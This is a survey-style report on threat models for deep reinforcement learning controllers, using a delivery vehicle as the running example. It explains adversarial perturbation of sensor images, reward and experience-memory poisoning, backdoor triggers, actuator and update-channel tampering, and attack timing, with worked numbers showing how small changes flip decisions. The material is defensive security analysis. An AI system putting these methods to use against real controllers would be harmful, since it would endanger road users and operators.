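# Threat models for deep reinforcement learning: vulnerabilities, attack vectors and adversary capabilities

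## The learning controller and the parts of a threat model

Deep reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes in sensor readings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, training adjusts the weights of a neural network to favour actions that bring more reward. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, listed driverless vehicles, robot arms, smart grids and air traffic management among the fields where researchers were applying the method, and noted that some robotics applications were already in use.

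Such controllers move heavy or expensive things, so somebody may want to interfere with them. A threat model is a set of explicit assumptions about what needs protecting, who might attack it and why, what the attacker knows and can access, and how much the attacker can change. No controller is robust against an attacker who can rewrite its software at will, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if its author specifies the attacker.

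### One pass of the loop

The example from here on is a small driverless vehicle that delivers parcels across a town. A neural network steers it and sets its speed. At one moment, the vehicle is approaching a parked van on a wet street, and a cyclist hidden behind the van is coming the other way. The *state* is this whole situation, including the cyclist. The *observation* is what the sensors report of the state, here a camera image, some distances from a laser range-finder and a satellite position fix, none of which shows the cyclist. The network turns the observation into an *action*, such as waiting behind the van or pulling out. The world then moves to a *next state*, and the loop repeats. During training, software also computes a reward at each step, perhaps from how much closer the vehicle has come to the delivery address.

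Papers in this field often write *s* for both the state and the observation. Separating them is useful for security because an attacker can change the observation without changing the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a separate set of observations and a probability for each one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes o = h(s), where h stands for the sensors. If a camera is filming a van, an attacker who tampers with the feed changes o but not s, while an attacker who moves the van changes s, and the camera records that change accurately.

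### The loop in numbers

The standard formal description is the *Markov decision process*, a tuple (S, A, R, P, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. R assigns a reward to each transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Behzadan and Munir omit γ from the tuple and introduce it later, which makes no difference to the description.

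A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the vehicle receives 1 point for each stretch of street it covers and 10 for delivering the parcel. It pulls out past the van (1), covers the next stretch (1) and delivers (10). The return is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. If it first waits one step for the street to clear, each reward comes one step later, so the return falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

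This calculation favours pulling out because it leaves out the cyclist. Suppose one attempt in ten ends in a collision at the second step, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip. The return for that attempt is 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For pulling out it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−44) = 4.6, and for waiting it is 9. An optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q, so the vehicle waits.

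Those values depend on the street, so altering a camera image doesn't change them, but it can change the network's estimates of them. If an altered image raises the estimate for pulling out from 4.6 to 9.5, the vehicle pulls out, even though the chance of hitting the cyclist is still one in ten.

### How the controller learns

A *deep Q-network* (DQN) learns the estimates. It takes an observation and outputs one Q-value for each action. The training program compares the chosen action's value with a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. For example, if the network's estimate for waiting is 7, the reward is 0, the best value in the next state is 10 and γ is 0.9, then the target is 9 and the estimate moves up towards it. The program computes the target with an older copy of the network, which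 it refreshes at intervals, because a target that shifts with every update makes training oscillate. During training, the controller also takes some actions at random so that it tries actions with low current estimates.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the network outputs action probabilities. The program collects a batch of runs with the current policy and checks whether the return after each action was higher or lower than usual for that state. It then raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly, while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It makes several updates from each batch before discarding it. PPO works well with continuous actions such as steering angles, whereas a DQN needs a short list of actions to choose from.

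A DQN stores past steps in an *experience memory*, or replay memory, and trains on random samples from it. Each record contains a state, action, reward and next state. Random sampling breaks up runs of consecutive steps, which are too similar to make good training data. An attacker can exploit the memory because the DQN can reuse one false record in many later updates.

Both methods need a great many steps. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained a DQN on the video game Pong, and it took about 1.5 million iterations, or some 16 hours, to reach a winning average of 51 per cent against a modest computer opponent. Developers can't let a vehicle make that many mistakes on a public street, so they train in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state and the reward in place of the real world. *Autonomous Vehicle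 Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training beforehand reduces the computation needed while driving, but that transferring a policy to a physical vehicle is hard, especially when it must react to momentary sensor readings without a map. An attacker who has the same simulator can also use it to rehearse attacks.

In most designs, training ends when the developer freezes the weights and installs the network in the vehicle. During *deployment*, the mapping from observations to actions is fixed, so the reward no longer affects it. Tampering with the reward therefore matters only during training, while tampering with the camera matters during both training and deployment. A controller that keeps learning during deployment remains vulnerable to both kinds of tampering. Some policies also continue to choose actions partly at random after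 training, and Behzadan and Munir point out that this makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary behaviour.

### The parts of a threat model

A *vulnerability* is a property of the system that an attacker can exploit. In the vehicle, a change in the camera image too slight for a passenger to notice might switch the network's choice from waiting to pulling out. The vulnerability could also be something more ordinary, such as a maintenance port without a password.

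The *attack surface* is every point where an attacker could read or change the system's inputs, outputs or components. The vehicle's attack surface includes the street, the cameras, the satellite receiver and the wires to the steering motor. It also includes the simulator, the reward code, the experience memory and the file of trained weights at the developer's office. Fan and colleagues treat the complete deployed controller as the target, including any filter that adjusts the network's output before the machine acts on it. This boundary seems right because the filter may catch the network's mistakes.

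An *attack vector* is a route through the attack surface to a particular violation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) suggested but did not test one that uses paint on a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. The route runs from the road through the camera and the network to the steering, and the violation is that the car leaves its lane. Forging satellite signals during training would be another vector against the same car. The reward software would credit progress that the car never made, and the car would learn a bad policy.

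*Capability* covers what the attacker knows, which channels the attacker can read or write, when, and within what *budget*. The painter has watched the vehicle on its rounds but has no copy of its network. The painter can reach the road at night but never the electronics, and has a budget of perhaps one square metre, the most that can be covered without drawing attention. In papers, the budget is usually a number ε that caps the change to each pixel or sensor value, sometimes with a further cap on how many time steps the attacker may alter.

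The full threat model for this case would specify that the vehicle must stay in its lane, and that the attacker wants it to leave the lane, has seen it drive but lacks its weights, and can paint up to a square metre of road before it passes. If any of these conditions changes, a test result may no longer apply.

Published threat models differ in how much of this they specify. Huang and colleagues describe theirs in one sentence, as an adversary who can add small changes to the policy's raw input, and then vary the adversary's knowledge between experiments. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 paper has a section on its threat model. Their attacker wants the DQN to learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the target copy refreshes, but not the exact architecture. The attacker can change the pixels of the game screen by less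 than ε, but cannot change the score. Knowledge of the reward is a more plausible assumption for Pong, where the score is public, than for a delivery firm whose code is private, although Behzadan and Munir note that an attacker might estimate the reward from observed behaviour.

### Safety, security and learning opponents

Safe reinforcement learning is a neighbouring field that deals with accidental failures, not ones caused by an adversary. It adds a cost to the Markov decision process, for instance 1 for every step that the vehicle spends too close to a pedestrian, and seeks the highest return among policies whose expected cost stays under a limit.

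Behzadan and Munir argue in the 2018 paper that safety of this kind does not guarantee security, because deliberate changes to the sensory input can force a navigation agent into collisions even if its policy is provably safe. The argument applies to any proof that assumes the sensor readings are true, since a vehicle given a false observation takes the action that would be right if the observation were true.

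The evidence they cite is weaker than the claim. It comes from their own earlier study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), in which a second vehicle learned to ram a target vehicle in the racing simulator TORCS. The attacking vehicle did not alter any sensor readings, and neither of the two targets tested had a safety proof. The target driven by a deep reinforcement learning policy was hit after 51 seconds on average, and the one driven by a conventional predictive controller was hit after 22 seconds.

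Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They trained policies for simulated robots that almost never broke their safety limits, then altered the observations within a small bound. In a task that rewards a car for speed between two boundaries, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.16 to about 184. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only task performance would have noticed nothing wrong. Any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy must break the safety limit, so an attacker can cause violations by pushing the reward above that level. However, these policies had a good safety record but no proof of safety, and the attacker had access to the victim's network and value estimates.

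A proof can in principle account for an attacker. Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the cost under attack, and the bound rises with how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is below the worst possible cost only if the attacker has a very small budget, with a shift of at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

Recordings of safe behaviour, which developers release so that others can learn safe control, can also help an attacker. Fan and colleagues used 20 such episodes to build an attack on a controller without ever querying its network. The attacker also needed a matching simulator to prepare the attack and the ability to rewrite the sensor readings during operation. In 12 of 15 conditions across four simulated robot tasks and one driving map, the attack did more damage than every alternative with the same access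 to the controller.

Adversarial reinforcement learning, a third field, studies agents that learn in competition with one another. The ramming vehicle is one example. Another is the opponent in *ARC* (2021), a study of driving policies in which an agent learns to provoke collisions with the vehicle behind it. Constraints on the agent keep every collision avoidable, so any crash counts as the rear vehicle's mistake. Both opponents are testing tools with no malicious purpose. Behzadan and Munir note that security overlaps only partly with this field, because an attacker need not be a learning agent; the person with the paint roller, for example, is not one.

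### Where the subject began

Research on attacks against these controllers began with two reports in early 2017. Behzadan and Munir interfered with what a DQN learned, and Huang and colleagues degraded the performance of trained policies. Both exploited a weakness already known in image classifiers, which is that slight changes to the input can cause errors. Behzadan and Munir wrote that the few papers that followed each addressed a narrow part of the problem, and in 2018 they proposed a general threat model that covers the attack surface and the attacker's capabilities and objectives, in both training and deployment.

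Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the 2018 paper a decent initial review that did not properly cover the state, the action, the model and the reward. The criticism is too harsh about the reward, which the 2018 list of components includes, but it is fair about the model's weights, which the list omits. Wu and colleagues instead name five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies.

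## Security requirements: what an attack can violate

Computer security classifies failures as violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Behzadan and Munir adapted these categories to learning controllers in their 2018 paper. For example, a delivery vehicle can stay in its lane and still fail its owner by arriving hours late or leaking its neural network to a competitor.

*Confidentiality* means keeping the controller's reward function, training algorithm and settings, and learned policy secret from attackers. Someone who obtains the policy has taken a commercial asset and can prepare more precise attacks. *Integrity* is the controller's ability to learn and carry out policies as its designer intended. *Availability* is its ability to train or act when needed. An attacker can violate availability by preventing training from settling on a stable policy (converging) or by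 stopping the controller from responding to changes around it.

Behzadan and Munir mention theft of the experience memory elsewhere in the paper, but their definition of confidentiality leaves out the training data, and therefore the people filmed by the vehicle's cameras. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead uses "privacy" to cover leaks of both training data and information about the model. This broader category is better for a vehicle that records streets.

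### Which attack violates what

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the requirement each attack violates. The last column below is this report's own application of Behzadan and Munir's definitions to the same goals.

| Attacker's goal | Example | Demontis and colleagues | Behzadan and Munir's definitions |
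|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the trained controller to a chosen state | The car drives into a dead end | Integrity | Integrity |
| Minimise the trained controller's return | The car hits the guardrail | Integrity | Integrity, or availability if the car stops responding |
| Plant a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears | The car misbehaves at a stop sign with a yellow sticker | Integrity | Integrity |
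| Teach a bad policy for particular states | The car leaves roundabouts by the wrong exit | Integrity | Integrity |
| Teach a policy of the attacker's choosing | The car learns to drive on the wrong side of the road | Availability | Integrity |
| Prevent learning of the intended policy, with no particular alternative | The attacker flips the sign of some rewards | Availability | Availability if training never converges, integrity if it converges on a bad policy |
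| Copy the policy | A competitor clones the car's driving | Privacy | Confidentiality |

The clear disagreement is over how to classify an attack that makes the controller learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. Demontis and colleagues count this as a loss of availability because the developer ends up without a usable policy. Behzadan and Munir classify "forcing it to learn incorrect policies" as a breach of integrity. Their 2017 attack on the Pong controller does this, but Demontis and colleagues describe it as a denial of service.

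For attacks during training, Demontis and colleagues reserve "integrity" for those that leave the controller's behaviour normal outside certain states, because such damage is hard to notice. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line for classifiers. They list data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data, as an attack on availability, but they classify poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples as an attack on integrity. However, they also define an integrity violation as making the system's output serve the adversary's objective, and a car that an attacker has trained to drive on the wrong side of the road fits that definition well.

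The choice of label affects what an operator monitors. Availability checks would test whether training converged and whether the car responds in time, and the car that drives on the wrong side of the road would pass both. Switching to a standby copy, the usual remedy for an outage, would not help because the copy would contain the same policy. Behzadan and Munir's label is therefore more useful here, because it leads the operator to compare what the car learned with what the designer wanted. The share of states in which the car misbehaves is worth recording separately, because a car that goes wrong only at roundabouts may be nearly useless in a town full of them.

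The choice also changes what the research appears to cover. Ten of the 54 attacks in the survey's catalogue have goals that count as availability violations. Nine of them teach the victim a policy chosen by the attacker, which Behzadan and Munir's definitions count as an integrity violation. The one remaining availability attack occasionally flips the sign of the reward. The survey's table lists no availability violations for trained controllers. One attack in the catalogue lowers the average speed of a group of cooperating vehicles. Demontis and colleagues classify it as minimising return, and therefore as an integrity violation, though passengers might reasonably call it a loss of service.

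### Chance, delay and a van that somebody moved

If a policy still chooses partly at random after training, integrity has to be a property of its action probabilities. Suppose that behind a parked van, the delivery vehicle's policy gives waiting a probability of 98 per cent and pulling out 2 per cent. If the vehicle pulls out once, nobody can tell from that action alone whether an attacker interfered. Over 200 such encounters, pulling out about 4 times would be normal, but 12 or more times would happen by chance with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

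Counting doesn't help against an attacker who interferes only once, when the cyclist is coming. To investigate that case, an engineer needs the untampered observation and the random number that selected the action to recompute what the vehicle should have done. The random number also needs protection. Vassilev and colleagues include its generator in the source code that an attacker might modify, and a biased generator could make the vehicle pull out far too often even if the network computed the right probabilities.

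Behzadan and Munir count preventing convergence as a breach of availability, but an attack may only delay it. An attack that doubled the training time of their Pong controller would have breached availability only if somebody needed the controller sooner, so the availability requirement must include a deadline. If a developer stops training after a fixed number of steps, training finishes on time but produces a worse policy, which is a violation of integrity.

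A correct action can also arrive too late. If the vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second and its braking command reaches the brakes 0.3 seconds late, it covers an extra 2.4 metres. This breaches availability under both definitions, since Behzadan and Munir require action "when needed" and Vassilev and colleagues require timely access. A check on the network's output finds no error, because the network chose correctly for the observation it had. But the state has changed by the time the command arrives, and the right action may now be to swerve. A check at the brakes would then record a wrong action, and an engineer reading the log could look for a fault in the policy.

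Vassilev and colleagues describe *energy-latency attacks*, availability attacks that deliberately slow a network and require only the ability to submit inputs. Researchers have developed these attacks for image and language tasks, but Demontis and colleagues knew of no demonstration against a reinforcement learning system. Operators are still at risk, because an attacker could also delay the command by overloading the link between the network and the brakes, which requires no machine learning.

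When an attacker moves the parked van, the observation is still accurate and the vehicle follows its learned policy exactly. If integrity means only that actions follow the policy, a resulting collision does not violate integrity. Behzadan and Munir's reference to the designer's intentions can cover this case only if the designer has written down what the vehicle must achieve.

### Turning a requirement into a number

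"The vehicle must drive well under attack" is too vague to test. A testable version names the permitted attacks and sets a limit. Let B be the set of attacks ν within the attacker's budget, G the return and π the policy. A floor on return is then

min over ν in B of E[G | π, ν] ≥ G_min

In the example from the previous section, waiting behind the van has an expected return of 9. The developer might require a return of at least 7, whatever an attacker does with one square metre of paint. Testing can only show that the vehicle fails this requirement. If the most damaging attack the testers find lowers the return to 7.5, a better attacker may still get it below 7. Only a proof covers every attack in B, and the bound Liu and colleagues derived is informative only for very small budgets.

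The testers must also calculate G with the reward the designer intended. If an attacker has changed the reward software, the training records will show excellent scores for the car on the wrong side of the road.

A floor on return can't stand alone. The car that Liu and colleagues attacked earned more reward while it broke its safety limit, so it would have passed any floor that it met before the attack. The developer therefore needs a ceiling on the probability of breaking a safety constraint:

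max over ν in B of Pr(collision during a trip | π, ν) ≤ δ

Verifying a small δ takes a great deal of testing. If the vehicle completes n independent trips under one attack without a collision, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a collision under that attack is below about 3/n. A ceiling of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 collision-free trips for each attack. Few developers could run that many outside a simulator, and simulated results depend on how well the simulator matches the street.

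A response deadline limits the time from the camera's exposure to the movement of the brakes. Suppose the vehicle makes ten decisions a second and must meet the deadline for 99.9 per cent of them. It may miss one every 100 seconds on average, which could be harmless. But ten misses in a row would leave it without a timely command for a second. An attacker can choose when the misses occur, so the requirement should also cap the number of consecutive misses.

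Demontis and colleagues list attack success rate, loss of return, collision rate, time to collision and traffic violations among the available measures of an attack's effect. They found that the studies they reviewed largely leave out latency, sensor noise and the physical feasibility of the attack. A developer can therefore find published figures to compare with a minimum return requirement, but hardly any for a limit on the agent's response time.

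The limits can also conflict. In slides for NIST, Vassilev gives accuracy and adversarial robustness as an example of attributes that a developer can't maximise together. A vehicle that keeps its return above 7 under attack might have a return below 9 without an attack, and its owner has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up.

### Why a plant puts confidentiality last

Industrial control engineers generally rank safety and availability above confidentiality. This ordering applies to operational technology, the computers that run physical processes. NIST's guide to securing these systems is Special Publication 800-82 Revision 3.

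The ordering holds because a physical process continues when its controller stops. A chemical reactor keeps producing heat after the cooling controller fails, and the operators may have only minutes to act. A leaked cooling policy causes harm later, when a competitor uses it or an attacker plans a better attack with it, so the operators usually have time to respond. An office can also respond to a breach by disconnecting the computer that is leaking files, whereas disconnecting the cooling controller could itself cause an accident.

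A breach of any of the three requirements can reduce safety, and safety can conflict with availability. The delivery vehicle can usually pull over, so its designer can give up availability to protect people. The reactor's designer can do the same only if the plant has backup cooling. Integrity matters at least as much as availability in the reactor, because a cooling controller that responds promptly with a poisoned policy may do more harm than one that stops and raises an alarm. Operators who ranked availability above integrity would give that poisoned policy a higher priority under the survey's scheme than under Behzadan and Munir's, although the danger is the same.

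### What the official texts cover

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025) is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They name reinforcement learning as one way to train a model, but most of their definitions concern predictions and data samples. A false reward in the experience memory fits their definition of data poisoning, because the attacker has modified a training record. Their index has no class for tampering with an actuator. They also leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional security taxonomies, so a developer who relied on the NIST taxonomy alone would miss the maintenance port that has no password.

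The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Such systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address the following attacks:

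- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks

The article adds "model flaws" to this list and calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control all these problems.

The list only partly fits a reinforcement learning controller. A falsified record in the experience memory is clearly manipulated training data, but it is less clear whether altered reward code in a simulator counts. The list omits slowdown attacks, but an attacker who delays the brakes has altered the system's performance and so comes under the general rule. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no numerical limits. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so the developer still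 has to choose G_min, δ and the deadline.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in the products in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the later date covers only section A of Annex I. The Act as adopted in 2024 placed road vehicles in section B, to which Article 15 does not apply directly.

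Annex III includes critical infrastructure, so the 2027 date applies to many grid and water controllers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed, even if the technical standards meant to explain compliance are late. High-risk systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A private operator could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet Article 15.

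## Vulnerabilities and the attack surface

To violate any of these requirements, an attacker needs a weakness in the controller and a way to reach it. Some weaknesses are common to all neural networks. Others come from learning by trial and error, and a controller can have them even if its software contains no bugs.

### Weaknesses in the network and in learning

A neural network's output can change sharply when many inputs change slightly. Suppose a simple network computes the Q-value for a vehicle pulling out past a parked van by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.01. By raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering the rest, the attacker increases the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. This raises the estimate for pulling out from 4.6 to 9.6, and if the estimate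 for waiting stays at 9, the vehicle pulls out. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.05.

Real networks have many layers and are not linear, but for small changes they behave enough like this example for gradient attacks to work. These attacks calculate the most damaging direction in which to change each pixel. Wu and colleagues note that the sensitivity is greatest when the input has many dimensions, as an image does. They also cite experiments in which small changes cut the "accuracy" of trained agents by up to 40 to 60 per cent. They don't explain what accuracy means for a controller, so the figure is hard to compare with a loss of return.

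A DQN computes its training targets from its own estimates, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. If an attacker inflates the best value in a state by 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the target for the previous step rises by 4.5, and the target for the step before that can then rise by 4.05. Errors that recur at every step accumulate, so an extra 0.5 in every target eventually inflates the estimates by 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, or by 50 if γ is 0.99.

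The target uses the highest value in the next state, so the attacker only has to inflate the estimate for one wrong action. Even without an attacker, the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Behzadan and Munir describe a variant, double DQN, that reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. Their 2017 attack on the Pong controller manipulated the target by altering the next observation so that the older copy of the network favoured the attacker's action.

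Exploration makes poisoning harder to detect. Developers usually train classifiers on a fixed dataset, and a common defence against poisoning is to look for a shift in that data. A controller that explores shifts its own training data as it learns. The delivery vehicle might wander into dead ends in its first week of training and keep mostly to the main streets by its third, which would trigger this defence even with no attacker present. Exploration can also fail to repair the damage. If false records teach the vehicle that one street is slow, it will seldom drive there and so will collect few true records to correct the mistake.

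Poisoning defences for classifiers can also apply to some deep reinforcement learning systems, although Behzadan and Munir conclude that these systems need fundamentally different ones. Some controllers learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, so the usual checks for classifiers apply to them. A developer with a trustworthy simulator can also replay a stored action and compare the result with the record.

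Delayed reward makes it hard to find the cause of lost reward. The vehicle receives its 10 points only when it delivers the parcel, so if deliveries start to fail, any decision on the trip could be responsible. By contrast, a classifier's developer can check each answer against a correct label. The delay also makes small false rewards more powerful. With γ at 0.9, a delivery reward that arrives on the fiftieth step adds only 10 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.06, to the return from the first step, so a false reward of 0.1 on the first step would outweigh it. With γ at 0.99, the delivery adds about 6.1, and the false reward would have to be larger than that.

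Random actions can mask manipulation during training as well as after it, though they hide brief interference much better than persistent interference. Suppose a controller in training departs from its highest-valued action in 10 per cent of steps. Over 1,000 steps, that gives about 100 departures with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 10 more forced by an attacker would not stand out. At the same rate over 100,000 steps, the attacker would add 1,000 departures against a standard deviation of 95, and a simple count would reveal them.

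### Errors that add up

A controller's actions change what it observes next, so its errors can compound, whereas a classifier's error on one picture doesn't change the next picture. Suppose a vehicle is passing a parked van with 0.5 m of clearance, and each altered image makes it steer 0.1 m closer. After five altered images, the vehicle touches the van. At ten decisions a second, this takes half a second, and each movement may look normal on its own.

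The calculation assumes that the attacker alters every image. If some images are accurate, they show the vehicle that it is off course, and a good policy steers back. Suppose it recovers 0.05 m on each step with a true image, until it is back on course:

| Images altered | Result |
|---|---|
| Every image | Contact after 5 steps |
| Every second image | Contact after 17 steps, 9 of them deceived |
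| Every third image | The vehicle is never more than 0.1 m off course |

More generally, if the attacker alters a share p of the images at regular intervals, with a push d per deceived step and a recovery r per true step, the average drift per step is

p × d − (1 − p) × r

The drift is positive when p is greater than r / (d + r), which is one third here. An attacker who can alter only a tenth of the images over a trip could still cause a collision by altering five in a row beside the van. The threat model should therefore limit how many images in a row the attacker can alter, as well as the overall fraction.

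The real recovery rate may fall as the vehicle drifts, because its camera then records views that were rare in training. The network's estimates are less reliable for these views, so the vehicle may make further mistakes without more interference.

Ilahi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clark and colleagues sent a robot down wrong routes by tampering with its sensor data. The robot returned to the correct route once the tampering stopped, which limited the damage but also left little evidence for an investigator. But some situations leave no time to recover. Sun and colleagues developed an attack that predicts the most damaging moment to attack, and in the TORCS racing simulator it needed to alter only one step.

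### The five components of the 2018 list

Behzadan and Munir divide the attack surface into the environment, sensors, reward signal, experience memory and actuators. They write an attacker's change to the environment as

s′ = s + δ

and a sensor reading as

o = s + α

Here δ is the change to the state and α is the error in the reading, which may come from ordinary noise or from the attacker.

Falsifying a sensor reading and changing the environment can give the network the same input but lead to different outcomes. Suppose the vehicle tries to keep 0.5 m from a movable barrier and is at that distance now. An attacker can raise the distance reading to 0.7 m either by adding 0.2 m to it or by dragging the barrier 0.2 m away. In both cases, the network steers the vehicle 0.2 m towards the barrier. If the attacker moved the barrier, the vehicle is now 0.5 m away, as intended. A false reading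 doesn't change the real state until the controller acts on it, so if the attacker falsified the reading, the real distance was still 0.5 m before the vehicle moved and is now 0.3 m.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes state attacks from observation attacks. In a state attack, the attacker replaces the state s with s†, and the observation, reward and next state all follow from s†. In an observation attack, the attacker replaces the observation o with o†, which changes the controller's action, but the reward and next state still depend on the true s and the action taken.

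The distinction also affects how hard it is to find a defence. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the attacker can alter observations, computing the best defence is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. If the attacker can change only states, actions and rewards, the defender can efficiently compute the best policy among those that use only current information. One reason for the difference is that false observations leave the defender unsure of the true state.

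The 2018 formulas are flawed because they add the sensor error directly to the state. This works for a distance but not for a camera image, where o = h(s) + α would be more accurate. Behzadan and Munir also blur their own distinction later in the paper, when they use s′ = s + δ for an attacker who intercepts and alters the controller's input. Their table of attacks lists Clark and colleagues' experiment under "State", although the attackers used artificial ultrasonic pings to deceive a distance sensor.

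The other three components matter mainly during training. An attacker can corrupt the reward signal, for instance by forging satellite positions. The attacker can also insert or modify records in the experience memory, while training is running or between sessions. A DQN is more exposed to this than PPO because only the DQN keeps old records.

Tampering with an actuator has an immediate effect and a delayed one. If an attacker blocks the brake command from the vehicle's network and the vehicle hits something, the crash is the immediate effect. The delayed effect occurs if the vehicle is still learning. Its memory gains a record that pairs "brake" with a reward of −50, and training on that record lowers the estimated value of braking. The sensor readings and reward in the record are accurate, but the action is wrong because the vehicle did not brake.

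### What the list left out

The table below adds five components that the 2018 list omitted. Researchers have since attacked several of them, and others are included because of how developers build and maintain these systems.

| Component | What an attacker can change | What goes wrong | On the 2018 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Obstacles, road surface, other road users | The true state changes, and accurate sensors report it | Yes |
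| Sensors | Camera images, distances, position fixes | The controller acts on a false observation | Yes |
| Reward signal | The reward code or its inputs | Training favours the wrong actions | Yes |
| Experience memory | Stored training steps | The controller learns repeatedly from false records | Yes |
| Actuators | Commands to the steering or brakes | The vehicle does something its policy did not choose | Yes |
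| Stored weights | The file that holds the trained network | The controller errs even on true observations | No |
| Simulator | The rules that produce the next state and reward | The policy suits a world that does not exist | No |
| Software components | Training code, sensor software, control software | Any of the failures above | No |
| Messages between agents | Positions, speeds and intentions that other vehicles send | The controller responds to false reports | No |
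| Update channel | New weights or training contributions in transit | Many vehicles receive the same bad policy | No |

An attacker who changes the stored weights of a self-driving car's network doesn't have to tamper with the camera or the street. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack by Huai and colleagues that modifies a trained network without affecting its performance. The attack targets the network's interpretation, which is the explanation an engineer extracts for why it chose an action. A test drive would not reveal the change, but comparing the weight file with a protected original would.

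Wu and colleagues put changes to a model's structure or weights in a separate class and describe them as more covert than poisoned data. However, the three studies they discuss in that class all involve copying a controller's policy, not changing it. Copying violates confidentiality and requires only the ability to observe or query the controller, whereas changing the weights violates integrity and requires write access. Grouping both attacks in one "model" class obscures this difference, and a defence against one would do little against the other.

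Simulators and other software extend the attack surface to the developer's suppliers. A malicious simulator can supply false transitions and rewards even when the learning code works correctly. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, note that an attacker might also alter the training code. They point out that sensors need their own software, and that other software translates the network's output into vehicle commands. A fault in either could defeat a secure policy.

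Cooperating vehicles also exchange messages, for example to travel in a close convoy or merge at a junction. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate malicious messages and found that many leading methods for communicating agents were vulnerable. Their defence, which reconstructs messages, significantly improved robustness. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) designed ways to choose which agent to attack, which messages to alter and when, as well as new ways to calculate the alterations. Together, these methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios tested. Though mixed, this result shows that some messages are more valuable to an attacker than others.

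An attacker can defeat a team of agents by deceiving just one of them. Ilahi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues altered a single agent's observations in the strategy game StarCraft II, cutting its team's win rate from 98.9 per cent to 0. The attack changed observations rather than messages, but the result suggests that an attacker doesn't need access to every vehicle in a convoy.

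Update channels can spread the damage further. Demontis and colleagues note that manufacturers may periodically update the policies of vehicles already in use. An attacker who replaced one of these updates could put the same bad policy into a whole fleet. In *federated learning*, updates also travel in the other direction. Each agent trains locally and sends its results to a server, which combines them into a shared policy. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues in which a few malicious agents corrupt the shared policy by poisoning their own training environments. The attackers don't need to break into the server, because it accepts their contributions as part of normal operation.

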